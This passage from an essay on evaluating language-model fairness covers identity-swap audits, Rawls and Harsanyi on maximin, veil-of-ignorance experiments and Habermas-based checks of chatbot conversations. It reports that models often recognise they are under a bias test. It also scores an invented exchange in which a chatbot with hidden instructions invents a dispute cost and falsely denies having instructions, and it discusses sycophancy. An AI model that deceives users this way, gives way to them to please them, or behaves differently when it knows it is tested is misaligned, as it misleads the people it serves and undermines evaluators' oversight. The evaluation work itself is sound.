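Recent audits vary widely in how well they control for noise. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi et al., February 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B with 30 requests for career advice, each sent as eight different people who varied in age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps," with younger men than with older US-born women, and the differences were nominally significant (p = 0.012 and p = 0.033).

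But Amiri-Margavi and colleagues collected only one reply per version, so they could not measure how much the hedging varies when the same person asks twice. They also compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures in each model, which makes 224 tests. About 11 of those would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. They call their findings exploratory, which seems right, especially since the difference is less than one hedging word per reply.

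*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework designed to make such tests easier to reproduce. The tester records the purpose of a prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar two answers must be to pass. The software then generates pairs of prompts from a collection of 1,508 stereotypes and compares the answers.

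The results depend heavily on how the software measures similarity. GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of the tests with one measure and at most about 6 percent with another, using the same pass mark. Parziale and colleagues adopted the measure that flagged the most failures, which is a good choice only if the flagged answers are unfair. They report no comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt. Some of their pairs also contain questions that deserve different answers, such as how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men.

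*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest statistics of the three studies. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's gender or whether the trial was broadcast, to produce 177,100 versions. They then asked 16 models for a prison sentence. They left out some cases in which the fact was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

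To separate bias from chance, Hu and colleagues counted how many of 96 changes significantly affected the length of a defendant's sentence. About five would do so by chance at the 5 percent level. Of the 15 models they ran at the least random setting, 14 showed significantly more effects than chance would explain. When the defendant's gender made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, much as they do from human judges. Running the models at a more random setting reduced the number of significant effects, perhaps because the noise hid them.

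Newer models have superseded those in all three audits. The version of GPT-4 dates from January 2024, and CAFFE's other two models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, were already old when Parziale and colleagues tested them. Hu and colleagues used mostly small and mid-sized models that do not reason step by step before answering. The audits are therefore more useful as examples of method than as evidence about current models.

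Audits of newer models have mostly found smaller differences. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews found none in 1,386 comparisons of how 17 models would treat patients in pain, although they could not rule out moderate differences in some opioid decisions. But *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of financial guidance in India, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Jains over Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 treated religious groups much more evenly.

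Some of the good results might occur because models can detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The models also ranked these applicants equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a preference. Adding applications of different quality lowered the recognition rate to 2 percent. An evaluator can also invent social groups, so the model has no familiar labels to react to.

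### How the test differs from the veil

Rawls's parties do not know who they are, but they choose rules with general facts about poverty, illness and prejudice in mind. The identity swap test differs in requiring the model to answer as if it did not know who was asking.

This requirement is closer to a definition from computer science. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) quotes Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' 2012 proposal that people who are similar with respect to a task should be treated similarly. If d(x, y) measures how much two people differ for the task, the outcomes they can expect may differ by at most d(x, y). The identity swap test covers the case where d(x, y) is zero. The definition limits how much treatment may differ but does not require any difference, so a model that gives everyone the same useless reply satisfies it.

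Cerbone also suggests that algorithms already operate behind a veil of ignorance, because they have no self to be concerned about. But an algorithm with no interests of its own can still use information about other people's identities. The models that Hu and colleagues tested had nothing to gain from anyone's prison sentence, and they still gave different sentences to men and women.

A model can pass the identity swap test by treating everyone equally badly. Young and Matthews took 50 cases from an existing set written by a clinician. In all 50, the clinician's answer was to offer a low dose of an opioid. Depending on the model and its settings, the reference patient, a White man, got the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of replies. A model that gives nearly everyone too much shows no gap between Black and White patients. The evaluator should therefore report the quality of the answers for each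 group as well as the difference between groups.

A model can also fail this test by giving a more helpful answer. Suppose the slot says "I'm a wheelchair user" instead of giving a name, and the model adds that the tenant can ask the tribunal for an accessible hearing room. An evaluator who counted every difference between answers as unfair would mark that addition as a fault.

### Iris Marion Young and Charles Mills on impartiality

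The political philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to the ideal of impartiality in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argued that nobody can reason without a particular standpoint, and that people who try usually end up presenting a dominant group's view as everyone's. She criticized Rawls's original position for removing the differences between the parties, which leaves nobody to speak from a different experience. Equal treatment can then keep a disadvantage in place. An employer that gives no one leave for childbirth treats men and women identically but disadvantages only women.

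Her objection applies to the standard answer a language model gives everyone. A model might tell every tenant to phone the landlord, put the complaint in writing and then file a claim online. This is good advice for a confident native speaker with a laptop, but it is harder to follow for someone who speaks little English and shares a phone with two relatives. The identity swap test does not detect this problem because both tenants get the same answer.

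Rawls mostly asked which principles would suit a well-ordered society, one whose members accept just rules and generally follow them. Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, argued in "'Ideal Theory' as Ideology" (2005) and other work that this gives little guidance for a society shaped by racial domination. He thought such a society needs principles for repairing past wrongs, and that ignoring its history favours those who benefited from it.

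In *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with Carole Pateman, Mills proposed a modified veil behind which people know that their society has a history of racial injustice and that they may be among its victims. They would then have a selfish reason to choose corrective measures. Some defenders of Rawls, including the philosopher Tommie Shelby, reply that fair equality of opportunity already condemns much racial disadvantage. Even if Shelby is right, his reply does not help the identity swap test, because the test does not measure opportunity.

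In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model would treat all groups the same. They argue that this assumption makes it easier to blame present inequalities on the groups themselves instead of on unfair starting points.

### Checking that answers respond to need

A defender of the identity swap test can accept much of this and add a second test, which checks that answers do change when material disadvantage changes. The evaluator keeps the name the same and changes a fact about the person's situation. In one version the tenant mentions that she has just lost her job, and in the other she doesn't mention money. Before reading any replies, the evaluator writes down what should differ between them and what should stay the same. For example, the reply to the tenant who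 lost her job should add that she may not have to pay the court fee, but both replies should give the same account of who is liable for a worn carpet.

Suppose that 70 percent of replies mention help with the fee when Emily says she has lost her job, and 15 percent do when she doesn't. The 55-point gap is a good sign, because it shows that the model is responding to need. If the evaluator repeats the test with Lakisha's name and gets 45 and 15 percent, the gap is 30 points, so the model responds less to her need than to Emily's. An identity swap test in which neither tenant mentioned money would have missed this difference, because replies to both women would mention help 15 percent of the time.

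Wang, Phan and colleagues applied this idea on a larger scale, with 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. One question describes a clothing store whose rules ban both baseball caps and hijabs, and asks which one the store might refuse to let a job applicant wear. The right answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion. One score measures how often the model picks the right group when groups should be treated differently. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero, and random guessing scores a third. Another score penalizes the model for treating groups differently when it should not. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognizing differences that matter.

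The models may not lack the relevant knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. Ten models did better on four benchmarks when asked to identify the relevant differences before deciding. There is also some evidence that one model can do well on both tests. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a training method that reduced differences between answers to matched prompts, while the models still adapted their answers when a person's identity was relevant.

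The evaluator still has to decide which disadvantages are relevant, and this depends on the question. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) told models to ignore a patient's insurance, income and housing, and counted any shift in urgency as unwanted sensitivity. This makes sense for deciding who sees a doctor first. It would be a poor rule for planning care after discharge, because a patient who sleeps in a car has nowhere to refrigerate insulin.

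Race is harder to classify. It does not affect whether six years of use wears out a carpet, so the evaluator who wrote the template was right to expect the same answer whatever the tenant's race. But suppose the tenant adds that she is Black and that her landlord returned the deposits of her White neighbours, whose carpets were just as worn. Her race is now relevant, and a good reply would tell her about discrimination law. An evaluator who had listed race as irrelevant to every question about deposits would mistake that advice for bias.

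## Choosing between answers without knowing whom they will affect

The identity swap test compares the answers that different people get. An evaluator can also use the veil of ignorance to compare answers to the same question, by asking which one a person would choose if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. This is closer to what Rawls's parties do. But an evaluator who does this with numbers soon has to take a side in an old dispute between Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi.

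### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding how its chatbot should respond when tenants ask about a deposit and a worn carpet. Answer A explains the law in detail and gives instructions for filing a claim online. Answer B refers the tenant to a free advice service and says little else. Answer C explains the law more briefly, then gives the advice service's phone number.

The evaluator lists the people each answer would affect, including those who did not ask the question, and estimates how well each person would fare on a scale from 0 to 10.

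| Position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who finds official forms easy | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Tenant with a friend who can help | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Landlord | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Tenant who reads little English | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Average** | **7.00** | **5.75** | **6.50** |
| **Worst outcome** | **1** | **5** | **3** |

The landlord does well under A because a precise account of what he may deduct saves him a hearing. The tenant who reads little English gets lost in A's instructions and misses the deadline. The advice service is slow, so nobody gets more than 6 from B, but it helps this tenant almost as much as it helps the others.

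The evaluator chooses as if they had an equal chance of being any of the four. An evaluator who wants the best average outcome chooses A, while one who follows maximin chooses B. A third might reject any answer that leaves someone below 3 and choose the remaining answer with the best average, which is C.

These three people are behind the same veil and have the same facts, and they disagree only because they use different rules for dealing with risk. The level of the floor matters just as much. A floor of 4 leaves only B, while a floor of 1 makes A the winner. An evaluator who sets the floor after seeing the scores can get any of the three answers, so the evaluator should set it beforehand and give a reason for it.

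The list of positions can change the result too. If the evaluator splits the last position into tenants who read little English and tenants who have no internet access, and gives both the same scores, A and C tie at 5.8. If the other three positions are equally likely, A has the best average when the last position has less than a 40 percent chance, C between 40 and about 45 percent, and B above that. Maximin doesn't use these percentages, but its result depends on whether the evaluator thought of the worst-off person. An evaluator who forgot the tenant who reads little English would choose A under every rule.

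Sometimes all three rules rank the same answer first, and the evaluator can recommend it without taking a position on risk. When they don't, the evaluator has to defend one of the rules.

### Harsanyi's case for the average

Harsanyi first argued from a veil of this kind in the 1950s. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restated the argument in a review of *A Theory of Justice*. A man who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it is expressing a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he chooses as though he had the same chance of being anyone in the society. With n people, that chance is 1/n. If their levels of well-being, or utilities, are u₁ to uₙ, his expected utility is

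(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ,

which is just the average. A rational person who maximizes expected utility behind the veil will therefore choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

Harsanyi thought maximin was plainly irrational as a general rule. In one of his examples, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids it, however safe flying is. In another example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Harsanyi argued that Rawls's difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, because he is worse off.

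Rawls agreed that the parties should treat the possibilities as equally likely if they have to use probabilities, but he objected to using probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose you can choose to receive $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, even if you never thought about it. Harsanyi argued that a person who follows maximin similarly acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain. In the carpet example, an evaluator who cares about average outcomes would choose B only if they thought they had at least a 45 percent chance of being the last tenant.

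Harsanyi also answered the worry that averages ignore how much people fear bad outcomes. He measured utility by the gambles people are willing to take, so the numbers already include how badly they want to avoid an outcome. On such a scale, a person is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 1 or 9. An evaluator's ratings from 0 to 10 rarely have this property. If people would much rather have the certain 5, the ratings understate how bad a score of 1 is, and the evaluator should adjust them before averaging. For example, replacing every score with its square root gives averages of 2.50 for A, 2.40 for B and 2.51 for C, so C now wins narrowly without any floor.

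### Rawls's reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* defends Rawls by pointing out that his parties face an unusual choice, which they make once, for their whole lives, and cannot renegotiate if things go badly. People who are not especially timid still insure their homes, and the parties have far more at stake. Even someone who loves taking risks should be careful, because a person born into a repressive society might have little freedom to take any. Examples like the flight to Chicago show that maximin is often a bad rule, which Rawls had already accepted, but not that it is always one.

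Rawls later put less weight on the absence of probabilities than on his other two reasons for maximin, which were that it guarantees an acceptable minimum and that the alternatives risk intolerable outcomes. This makes Harsanyi's point about the election bets less damaging, because a person who knew the odds exactly could still refuse to gamble with freedom of religion.

These reasons give little support to maximin in most decisions about a chatbot's answers. The company can usually estimate who is asking, and it can change the answer next week if the results are bad. Losing part of a deposit is unpleasant but not intolerable. Maximin is more plausible when the worst outcome is grave and permanent, as when a model answers questions about safe doses of a medicine.

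Rawls did not think maximin could rule out an option like C, even in his own theory. He called maximizing average utility above a guaranteed minimum "restricted utility," and conceded that it was much harder to argue against than utilitarianism without a minimum. If the minimum is acceptable, the parties face no disaster, and the argument for maximin no longer applies. So if a score of 3 is tolerable, an evaluator can't cite that argument as a reason to prefer B to C.

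Rawls did have another argument. In the excerpted summary of *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he calls maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things," and offers to defend the standard without the rule. His main reason for preferring the difference principle to restricted utility was reciprocity, meaning that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. Moving from B to C gives the first three people 2, 2 and 1 extra points but takes 2 from the last tenant, who could reasonably ask why he should lose points for their convenience.

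But reciprocity needs a starting point from which to measure gains and losses, and the scores don't provide one. The last tenant loses if the company moves from B to C, but gains if it moves from A to C. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measured gains from an equal division of income and wealth, not from people's current situations, which may reflect luck and past injustice. An evaluator using this argument has to say what equal treatment would have given each person. That is fairly clear for a sum of money but much less clear for a chatbot's advice.

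### Whether scale matters

Rawls replied that maximin was not meant for cases as small as the two patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" and asked whether Rawls really believed that morality changes above a certain number of people. A health service that serves millions also has to decide whether scarce treatment should go to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill.

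Harsanyi is right that a large population doesn't answer the objection his example raises. But Rawls didn't restrict the difference principle to the basic structure only because of population size. He also defined the least advantaged by their income, wealth and positions of authority, and assumed they could take part in economic life. By that definition, the cancer patient may not be among the least advantaged. This answers Harsanyi's objection but makes the difference principle less useful to an evaluator, since many questions people ask a chatbot are about health, safety or family trouble.

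Maximin also has problems unrelated to scale. It treats outcomes of 6, 6, 6, 5 and 9, 9, 9, 5 as equally good, because the worst-off person gets 5 in both. The paper *Original Position Arguments* traces a version of this objection to the economist Amartya Sen. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on.

Rawls himself raised another difficulty with maximin. Suppose one option gives either 0 or n, and the other gives either 1/n or 1. When n is 100, an evaluator using maximin would choose outcomes of 0.01 or 1 over outcomes of 0 or 100, and the choice would stay the same however large n became. Rawls replied that such choices do not arise in a society that also has equal liberties and fair opportunity, because its institutions keep the gaps from growing so large. No such institutions limit the gaps between candidate answers, so an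 evaluator who uses maximin should check whether the winning answer sacrifices large benefits to everyone else for a tiny gain to one person.

### What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls each worked out alone what people would choose, and they disagreed. In *Choosing Justice*, the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought they disagreed because one person can't foresee how a varied group will weigh its members' interests. Frohlich and Oppenheimer put the question to groups in a laboratory. Typically, five students discussed several principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one, knowing that chance would then assign each of them an income, which determined their pay.

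The groups could choose the highest average income, the highest minimum income, or the highest average with either a floor on the lowest income or a cap on the gap between top and bottom. More than three-quarters chose the average with a floor, which corresponds to answer C. Hardly any chose the highest minimum, which is Rawls's difference principle. Researchers in Poland repeated the early experiments.

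Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested Gabriel's proposal that people choose principles for AI behind a veil. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from fields of very different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The participant chose whether the assistant should help those with the best fields, to collect as many trees as possible, or help the most disadvantaged. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

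Afterwards, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in participants who would now benefit from switching principles.

| Study | Participants analysed | What was different | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the disadvantaged: odds ratio (95% interval) | Effect on keeping that choice or its rival despite a reason to switch: odds ratio |
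|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 |
| 3 | 707 | Played as a live video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | Not significant |
| 5 | 196 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant (p = 0.21) | Not significant |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would mean, for example, a rise from 50 to 72 percent. The two large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect because the interval in the first study is very wide. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66 percent of those who chose behind the veil kept that choice when it would now work against their own interests, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. The veil did not make people more likely to keep the other principle,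 which 29 percent kept after choosing behind the veil and 33 percent kept after choosing without it.

The results also suggest that the veil does more than make people choose cautiously for fear of ending up badly off. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentioning fairness when explaining the choice accounted for 51.2 percent. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have come up with a fair-sounding reason only afterwards.

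The experiment supports Rawls less than it might seem to. It offered no option with a floor, so people who would have preferred something like C had to choose between the two extremes. The wording may also have influenced participants' choices, because the description of one option included the phrase "the players who are most disadvantaged." When Study 5 replaced the descriptions with neutral labels, the effect was no longer significant, but the study was small and could have missed a moderate effect.

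The participants lived in the United Kingdom and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50 from the harvest. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), one of the researchers said it would be good to repeat the work with other uses of AI and in other cultures.

In other experiments, people behind a veil have made choices that Harsanyi would have favored. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine an equal chance of being each patient in a hospital dilemma. This made them more willing to take oxygen from one patient to save nine others. The instructions specified the equal chances, which gave people who took them seriously good reason to save the larger number. An evaluator who asks a panel to choose behind a veil should therefore report the exact instructions, including any mention of probability.

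### Whether a model can be the chooser

Panels are slow and expensive, so an evaluator may want to ask a language model to choose instead. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) gives a philosophical reason to consider this. People can't really forget who they are, and a rich person reasoning behind a veil still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A language model has no class, race or childhood to forget, but it has learned from the writing of people in many different positions. Neuman suggests that a model might reach impartiality by combining many identities into what he calls a "view from everywhere," rather than by removing them as Rawls proposed.

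Neuman does not assume that it works. A model could produce the same impartial-sounding paragraph about helping the worst off for several reasons. It might be reasoning as Rawls's parties do, averaging the opinions in its training data, or repeating the views of the educated, English-speaking institutions that produced much of that data. Or its developers might have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion. Neuman therefore proposes comparing a model's choices under different conditions, which an evaluator could adapt to the carpet example as follows.

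| Condition | What the evaluator tells the model | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Choose A, B or C, with no identity given | The model's usual choice |
| Assigned identity | "You are the landlord," or "You are the tenant who reads little English" | Whether the choice moves towards that person's interests |
| Veiled | You will be one of these people but do not know which | Whether the choice differs from the default and assigned conditions |
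| Equal probability | You have a one-in-four chance of being each person | Whether the model moves towards A, the best average |
| Population-weighted | Your chance of being each person matches how common their position is | Whether the choice responds to the numbers |
| Invented groups | Orins, Belans and Taves replace familiar groups, with the same incomes and needs | Whether the choice depended on familiar labels |
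| Reversed status | A historically dominant group is now the worst off | Whether the model helps those who are actually worst off |

The invented groups work like the identity swap test, except that the identities belong to the people an answer affects, not the person asking. If a model's answers protect the poorest group when it is called the Taves but not when it has a familiar name, they are probably influenced by training data about the familiar group. Neuman also recommends comparing models before and after the training that shapes their manners and values. If the preference for the worst off appears only after that training, it probably reflects the developer's choices.

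Passing all these tests would show that a model applies a rule consistently. It would not show that the rule is right, because a model that always chose C would only share the attitude to risk of most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups. Neuman similarly holds that a model cannot make a distribution legitimate by recommending it, and would use models to advise people and find neglected arguments.

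Some evidence indicates that models' choices are less stable than the idea of a view from everywhere suggests. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide goods fairly among a few people who valued them differently. They ran each problem 100 times per model and compared the results with people's choices in an earlier study.

In one of their examples, three standards divide the same items differently. One person values the three items at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Strict equality gives the first person the third item and the second person the first item, and discards the other, leaving each with 35. Maximin gives the first person the first item and the second person the other two, for 45 and 65. Both people are better off than under equality, though the gap between them is larger. The highest total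 comes from giving the first person the first and third items and the second person the second item, for 80 and 40.

People in the earlier study often preferred the most equal division, but the models rarely proposed it unless it had some other advantage. They more often looked for divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, and used maximin mainly to choose among those. Unless explicitly told to be fair, they tended to maximize the total.

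The way the researchers asked the question changed the models' apparent values. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seldom produced the most equal division, but consistently chose it from a list of options. An evaluator who asks a model to write the fairest answer might get something like A, then see the same model choose B over A when offered both. Perhaps these models could easily recognize an equal division but found it too hard to work one out. They date from 2024, and newer models are much better at calculation, so the gap may have narrowed. Evaluators can easily check for it by using both methods on the same problem.

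Hosseini and Khanna also found that all four models changed their decisions when given the role of one of the people receiving goods, while human decisions showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that a model is impartial because it has nothing to gain, since a sentence in the prompt changed the models' decisions even though they still had nothing to gain.

### What the scores leave out

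Rawls would not have let the parties trade basic liberties for higher scores. Suppose a town council asks a model what to do about a weekly demonstration that annoys shopkeepers and residents. The model could recommend banning it or moving it to a different street. If a ban scores 9 out of 10 for each of three groups of neighbours and 4 for the demonstrators, it averages 7.75 and passes a floor of 3. Moving the demonstration might score 7 for everyone, which is a lower average. Choosing the highest average above the floor would then favour the ban, because the loss of the demonstrators' right to assemble counts only as a low score.

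Raising the floor to 5 would exclude the ban in this case, but only by luck. If the demonstrators didn't feel strongly about demonstrating, the evaluator might give them a 6, and the ban would pass again. For Rawls, their right to assemble doesn't depend on how strongly they feel about it. An evaluator who follows Rawls on this has to remove answers that violate basic rights before scoring the rest, and needs an independent account of what those rights are. For many everyday questions, including the one about the carpet, no answers will need to be removed.

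The scores can also mislead when people have learned to expect little. A tenant whose landlords have always kept his deposits may hardly mind losing another, so an evaluator who asks him will record a small loss. Harsanyi wanted the chooser to adopt each person's own tastes, which is sensible for many things. As he pointed out, whether a dormitory should serve a lot of fish depends on how much the students like fish. But Rawls hid people's existing desires from the chooser because unjust conditions may have shaped them, so he would have counted the £400 even if the tenant hardly minded losing it. An evaluator can do the same by recording money, time and legal rights alongside satisfaction, and checking whether the verdict changes.

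The other omission is public justification. Because their principles will be public, Rawls's parties have to ask whether the people who do worst under those principles could openly accept them. He thought that people would resent learning that they had less so that people who were already better off could have more. He also wanted to avoid justifications that rest on complicated or speculative calculations, and applying a disputed rule for risk to estimated scores is such a calculation.

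Harsanyi thought this argument worked against Rawls. If the antibiotic goes to someone with a few months to live, the healthy patient who dies has a complaint too, and it seems at least as strong. So an evaluator can't satisfy the demand for justification by always favouring the worst-off person. The evaluator needs a reason that they could give to anyone on the list.

An evaluator can apply this by writing a sentence or two to the person who does worst under the recommended answer. To defend A, the evaluator would have to tell the tenant who reads little English that he missed his deadline because the instructions suited most other people. To defend C, the evaluator could tell him that the answer is in plain language and includes the number of someone who can help, and that sending everybody to the advice service would have made the queue longer for him as well. He might still disagree,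 perhaps because nobody at the service speaks his language. The evaluator could have missed that, and if so, the score of 3 was too high.

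## Checking a conversation with an AI against Habermas's rules of discussion

Habermas's rules of discussion suit a conversation better than a single answer because they are about how people respond to each other. In a conversation, the tenant who reads little English can ask what a word means, dispute a premise or explain that the advice doesn't suit him, and the evaluator can see in the transcript what the chatbot does next. An evaluator who writes a justification to him has to guess how he would respond.

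### From rules to observations

The table lists what an evaluator can look for under each of the three rules that Habermas took from Alexy and each of the four validity claims. The second rule has two rows because questioning an assertion and introducing one need different tests.

| Rule or validity claim | What to look for | What one transcript cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may take part | Whether people who write in another language or make spelling mistakes get a usable reply | Who never reached the chatbot |
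| Anyone may question an assertion | How many challenges get a reason, an explanation of why there is none, or a withdrawal | Whether the stated reason produced the answer |
| Anyone may introduce an assertion or express a need | Refusal rates for matching requests from opposing sides | The rates themselves, which take many conversations |
| No one may use coercion | Flattery, threats, false urgency | Instructions hidden from the user |
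| Intelligibility | Legal or technical terms without an explanation | Whether this user understood |
| Truth | How many factual claims the user could check, and how many hold up | Important facts that the evaluator does not know to look for |
| Rightness | Whether the reply states the norm behind its advice | Whether the people affected would accept that norm |
| Sincerity | Conflicts between what the chatbot tells the user and what it does | Any intention behind the words |

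To check the right to question an assertion, the evaluator can wait for users to object or supply the objections. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) supplied them systematically in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no obvious answer. A model judge identified the type of argument in each response, using a catalogue by the philosopher Douglas Walton, and adapted the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma. For an argument from consequences, for example, one such question is how likely those consequences are. After the model answered these questions, two model judges scored whether its claims were believable, relevant and sufficient to support its conclusion.

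The models failed on at least one criterion in 18 percent of the scored defences, and two of the nine models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. The models rarely contradicted themselves, and more often qualified a claim when challenged, usually without withdrawing it. Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring cannot distinguish evasion from a justified concession, which Habermas would welcome. An evaluator should therefore read the concessions and check whether the question exposed a real weakness.

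To test whether a model refuses some viewpoints more often than others, the evaluator writes pairs of requests that differ only in whose side they take. One might ask for a letter arguing that the landlord may keep the deposit, and the other for a letter arguing that the landlord must return it. If the model refuses 2 of 100 requests for the tenant's letter and 20 of 100 for the landlord's, landlords are less free than tenants to make their case.

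Flattery is harder to identify, because a compliment can be harmless. Giving up a correct answer to please the user matters more. *Language Models in Dialogue* (Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) says that training on human feedback can make this tendency, known as sycophancy, worse. An evaluator can test for it by continuing each test conversation in two ways. In one, the user objects without giving a reason ("I'm sure that's wrong"). In the other, the user adds a relevant fact, such as an iron burn in the middle of the carpet. Suppose the model changes its answer in 30 percent of the first set and 85 percent of the second. It responds to reasons, but it also gives way to nearly a third of the objections that offer none. If it changed 85 percent of its answers in both sets, giving a better argument would make no difference.

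Companies that offer chatbots usually give the model instructions that users do not see, and checking for these requires evidence from outside the conversation. Many are harmless, such as an instruction to keep replies short. A useful test, which follows from Habermas's account of covert manipulation, is whether the instruction would still work if the user knew about it. A tenant who learns that the chatbot was told to be brief can still use its advice, but she has a reason to distrust the advice if she learns that it was told to discourage her from claiming her money back.

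The evaluator records separately whether the user could check a factual claim and whether the claim is true. "The law is on his side" gives the user nothing to look up, even if it is true. Miehling and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness, which an evaluator can check against the facts, from honesty, which means that a speaker's words match the speaker's beliefs. Checking a model's honesty generally requires some estimate of its internal state, so a transcript can show that a statement is false without showing that it was a lie.

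### One exchange, line by line

Suppose a letting agency in England, which works for landlords, puts a chatbot on its website with hidden instructions to steer tenants away from formal disputes. The evaluator has a copy of these instructions.

| Line | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tenant explains that her landlord wants to keep £400 for a carpet that has worn thin in six years. She asks whether he can. | None |
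| 2 | The chatbot praises her clear question, tells her that landlords can deduct money for damage, and adds that most tenants are happier if they settle. | Truth: the first claim is checkable and true, but the second has no source. Coercion: the praise is a minor concern. |
| 3 | She objects that the carpet is worn, not damaged. | Counts as a challenge |
| 4 | The chatbot agrees that a landlord cannot charge for ordinary wear, and explains that he would have to show damage beyond what six years of use would cause. | Challenge: pass. Truth: checkable and true. Rightness: pass, because the norm is explicit. |
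| 5 | She asks how to dispute the deduction. | None |
| 6 | The chatbot advises her to offer the landlord half, because she would have to pay more than £400 to bring a dispute. | Truth: checkable and false, because deposit protection schemes offer a free dispute service. Coercion: fail, because the invented cost pushes her to settle. |
| 7 | She asks whether anyone has told the chatbot to discourage disputes. | Counts as a challenge |
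| 8 | The chatbot replies that it has no instructions and only wants to help. | Challenge: fail. Sincerity: fail, because the instructions contradict the reply. |
| 9 | She decides to offer the landlord £200. | None |

The chatbot answers one of two challenges properly. It makes four factual claims about deposits. She could check three of them, and two of those three are true. An evaluator without the agency's instructions would have to leave line 8 unscored, so any report of the results should mention what the evaluator could see.

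The evaluator should report these scores separately instead of averaging them, and point out which failure undermines the result. The praise in line 2 probably makes no difference, but the false cost in line 6 is her reason for giving up £200. She would have good reason to reconsider if she learned about the free service or the hidden instructions, even though the conversation is polite throughout and she and the chatbot seem to agree by line 9.

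The landlord is missing from all nine lines, so even a perfect score would not mean that he and the tenant had agreed on anything. His absence also makes the exchange different from what the Habermas Machine does, an AI system that drafts statements for groups whose members disagree.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists faced a similar problem in measuring how well politicians argue. Steenbergen, Bächtiger, Spörndli and Steiner based their Discourse Quality Index (DQI) on Habermas's discourse ethics in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003). Coders divide a debate into speeches and use seven categories to score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or should not decide.

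| Category | What coders record | Codes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Whether an interruption disturbs the speaker | 0–1 | 100% | – |
| Level of justification | How complete the reasons for a demand are | 0–3 | 73% | 0.62 |
| Content of justification | Appeals to group interests, the common good or neither | 0, 1, 2a, 2b | 88–100% | 0.78, 0.84 |
| Respect for groups | Negative, neutral or positive remarks about those a policy would help | 0–2 | 88% | 0.75 |
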